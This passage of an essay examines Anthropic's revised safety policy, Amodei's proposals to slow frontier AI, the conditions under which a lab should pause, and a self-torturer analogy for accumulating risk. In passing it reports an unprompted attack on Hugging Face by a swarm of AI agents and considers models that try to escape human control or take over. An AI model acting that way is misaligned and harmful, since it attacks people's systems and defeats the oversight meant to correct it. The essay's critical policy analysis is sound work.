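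If that writer was right, the revision was more honest than keeping a promise the company wouldn't have honoured. But Anthropic would have done better to retain a promise to stop in the worst cases even if rivals didn't, such as when there were clear signs that a very capable model was trying to harm people. Few people would want it to continue in those cases because a rival might. Version 3.0 contains no such promise. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July, so it revises the policy often enough to add one.

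### The call to slow down

Seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said two things had persuaded him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

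He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking anyone to halt training, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
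2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but companies that agree to slow down will need some way to check on each other.

Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably. Karpf thought Amodei was sincere but clearly put his commercial ambitions first, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would be much of a check. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf expected evaluators either to earn salaries like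 those of Anthropic's engineers, paid for by people invested in the company, or to end up applying for jobs there.

He is right that Anthropic can send a voluntary evaluator away. This is a good reason to want a law, which Amodei also asked for. In the meantime, a voluntary trial could show legislators what access evaluators need.

Anthropic has since gone beyond the first step. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company was holding back its newest model while it developed better protection against hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

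None of the situations in the February appendix clearly required this delay. A company can pause without having promised to and can break a promise to pause, but outsiders can't plan around a delay that depends on what the chief executive thinks in January.

### When Anthropic would leave the race

A delay of six weeks is much less than giving up frontier AI. In November Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That belief is a very weak condition for continuing, because something can be possible without being likely to happen in time. A surgeon may believe an operation could succeed and still be wrong to start it without the right instruments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complained that Amodei tends to assert, without argument, that AI will turn out well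 if everyone does their job. If Mowshowitz is right, readers can't tell what would change Amodei's mind.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a more useful answer in an interview with Rob Wiblin, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He wouldn't pause just because a model had reached a certain level of capability. If he had a strong case that the model wasn't trying to take over the world and would do more good than harm, he saw no good reason to stop. If it could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to, he wouldn't want to be part of building it and would do safety research instead.

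In the case between these, nobody is sure whether a model could take over or would want to. Karnofsky said the big question then is what a pause would accomplish. Announcing that Anthropic had stopped because its AI was unsafe might persuade governments to act or other companies to stop too. Or people might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on.

The uncertain case is also the one Anthropic is most likely to face, so in practice his answer depends on a political forecast. Leaders who would lose a fortune by stopping will find it easy to forecast that stopping would achieve nothing. The favourable reactions to Amodei's essay are some evidence that people wouldn't just laugh, but Altman and Musk gave up very little by approving of an essay.

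Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, thought Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race unilaterally. It could then work only on advocacy, or on alignment research that it gave away. Leaving would be less wasteful than it sounds, because the company could keep many of its staff and much of its knowledge. Its board could also write down now what would make it leave. For example, it could promise to stop frontier training if outside evaluators found that a model was trying to escape human control and Anthropic couldn't correct this within three months.

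### The self-torturer

It matters that the board does this in advance. In "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the man can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it where it is, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so every week he seems to have a good reason to turn it up and no reason not to. Yet at 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0.

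His preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. He can never work out where to stop by comparing each setting with the one before.

In Quinn's example, the man can try any of the settings at the start of each week, so he can compare settings far apart, such as 0, 50 and 100, and plan to stop at one where the money is worth the discomfort. Suppose he chooses 50. When he gets there, 51 will feel no worse and will pay another $10,000, but Quinn thought he should stop anyway. The man knew when he made the plan that he would be tempted in this way, so the temptation is no reason to abandon it. He could just as well have chosen 49 or 51, but he is better off with any bearable stopping point than with none.

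Someone who compares each new AI model only with the last one can make the same mistake. Several small risks can still be worth taking together, though. If each model adds 0.2 percentage points of catastrophic risk and its benefits justify that, the benefits of twenty such models may justify a total of 4 points. People go wrong when they treat each small risk as zero or measure it from a baseline that keeps rising.

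Competition raises the baseline. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that adds 0.2 points to the risk a rival's model already poses, and the rival then builds one that adds another 0.2. Once each company has built ten such models, the risk has risen by 4 points, although neither added more than 0.2 at a time.

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic can justify going ahead with a similar argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis. It must then compare its models with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve. These rules make it harder to ignore how much risk the company has come to accept, but they don't set a limit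 on that risk.

The old policy came closer to Quinn's plan, but it was harder to follow. The self-torturer can read the setting on his dial, whereas Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. He also controls the dial alone, but if Anthropic stops, its rivals can still increase the risk to everyone.

Whether Anthropic was right to drop its plan depends partly on what it had foreseen. According to the insider, the policy had always allowed for the possibility that rivals would refuse to stop, so that can't have surprised the company. It did learn more about how ambiguous the tests were, which gave it a good reason to redesign its thresholds but a weaker one to give up on stopping even if rivals didn't.

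A shared limit would address the problem of rivals because it would apply to them too. Amodei's November principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, which would be like Quinn's plan with a government setting the pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company had also promised a policy framework on the speed of development. Until there is a law, Anthropic could limit itself. For instance, it might use the marginal argument for at most two models in a row, after which outside reviewers would have to agree that the total risk was acceptable.

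Each verdict can still be right. Restricting Mythos was a good decision given the models that already existed. But the board also chooses the rule for taking the next step, and a good record on individual steps doesn't show that the rule is good.

### What past decisions predict

Supporters of Anthropic rely largely on a forecast that when AI becomes most dangerous, the company will act better than whoever would otherwise be in its place. That moment has not come yet, so the company's past decisions are some of the best evidence available.

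Some decisions are much better evidence than others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would give up its lead to avoid a disaster. She expects a company that would do this to delay a risky model eight times in ten. If a company that would never give up its lead has little to lose by delaying, it might still delay seven times in ten, so a delay should raise her confidence only to about 53%. If such a company has so much to lose that it would delay only twice in ten, a delay should raise her confidence to 80%.

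An expensive decision is still poor evidence if the company had no choice, or if outsiders can't find out what really happened.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Did it have a choice? | Can outsiders check it? | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Mythos in April | Probably large | Yes | Mostly | Fairly good |
| Turning off Fable 5 in June | Large | Hardly, after the government's order | Yes | Almost none |
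| Endorsing SB 53 | Some political risk | Yes | Yes, except for private drafts | Some |
| Dropping the promise to pause alone | Some reputation, but it gained freedom | Yes | Yes, in the published text | Counts against the forecast |
| Inviting outside evaluators | Small so far | Yes | Partly | Little yet |
| Delaying the newest model in November | Depends on what rivals release | Apparently | Yes | Some, and more if it extends the delay |

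Amodei acknowledged, as Mowshowitz noted, that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly decisions he listed in October. Those decisions can still help predict what Anthropic will do, even if its motives weren't pure. If Anthropic delays dangerous models because it fears bad publicity, it will probably keep doing so as long as bad publicity would hurt it. The motive matters if it might be absent when a delay is most needed, for example when the public doesn't know about the dangerous model.

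A bigger problem is that all of these decisions were small compared with the one that matters, which is whether to give up the lead for good. A man who turns down a bribe of $100 may not turn down $10 million. Giving up the lead could cost Anthropic's shareholders most of what they own, and Carlsmith has pointed out that the leaders have unusually large shareholdings and influence.

The company has also changed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a business that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity, is now worth more than $1 trillion, and is losing allies who helped create it. Anthropic's decision to withhold the first Claude in 2022, when it had few customers to disappoint, is therefore weaker evidence than what it does this winter.

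### From conduct to strategy

CA23 tries to infer Anthropic's whole plan from its conduct. The post calls this a "revealed strategy", after the way economists infer people's preferences from their choices. On this reading, Anthropic's plan is to race, pause for alignment research, then let AI improve itself to a far higher level and gamble on a pivotal act. A pivotal act is a single step, taken with very powerful AI, that changes the world enough to end the danger.

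This is a sensible way to judge the company from its decisions, because a long series of acts rules out some of the many strategies that one act can fit. CA23 also gives the case for the strategy before arguing against it. It says that making humanity lastingly safe is very hard and that few people have set out a complete plan for it. It adds that Anthropic's plan might even be the best one if there were hardly any danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals.

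However, Anthropic's conduct so far is mostly evidence that it races, and a company that never meant to pause for long would have done much the same. The evidence that it would pause comes mainly from what it has written. The first row of its February appendix closely fits CA23's account, since Anthropic promises there to delay only while it has a significant lead.

Amodei rejects part of this reading. He wrote in November that the race to the top is about setting an example for other developers, not about finishing a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. The November delay is consistent with both aims, because a company with either one would want better safeguards before a release.

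Anthropic's response to a proposed agreement would be more revealing. A company that mainly wants to set an example should willingly accept a limit that it can verify and that holds all developers to the same level. A company that plans to use its lead at the end will want to keep it and will look for reasons to refuse. So a critic who agrees with CA23 can say in advance what would count against that view.

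### Whether to give credit

Suppose a critic wants Anthropic to close but thinks it was right to delay its model in November. She still has to decide whether to say so publicly. Her praise could help the company hire engineers and reassure officials, probably more than an admirer's would, because nobody would expect it from her.

Amodei says many candidates join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If that is true, public approval helps make the race to the top work, and withholding it would give every developer less reason to be careful. But the approval also made Anthropic stronger, because all of those candidates went to work there.

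How a critic weighs these effects depends on what she believes about the industry. If she thinks rivals rarely copy good practices and a stronger Anthropic is very dangerous, she has a good reason to keep quiet. But silence also makes it harder for an employee to argue for a longer delay, because he can't say that outsiders will respect it if they condemn Anthropic whatever it does. And keeping quiet about a good decision is different from calling it bad, which would mislead people about what the company should do next time.

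People can also praise a company for the wrong thing. The writer who doubted that Anthropic would pause still thought the original policy had helped to make such policies common. That deserves credit, and so do the filters for biological questions, which Anthropic actually built. But people who praised the company for binding itself were praising a commitment it had kept the right to undo. When it did undo the commitment, their praise had already helped the company, and they couldn't take that help back.

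Karpf thought nobody could read Amodei's September essay neutrally, because people who trust him see responsible leadership in it and people who don't see a sales pitch. General praise of Anthropic will meet the same problem, so it helps to praise a practice that other companies could copy. Mowshowitz called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had answered Calvin at length, and asked everyone for more of the same. In the same essay, he called some of Anthropic's conduct deeply disappointing. The critic could likewise say that a six-week delay is better than none, that OpenAI and Google should match it, and that she still wants all three companies to stop.
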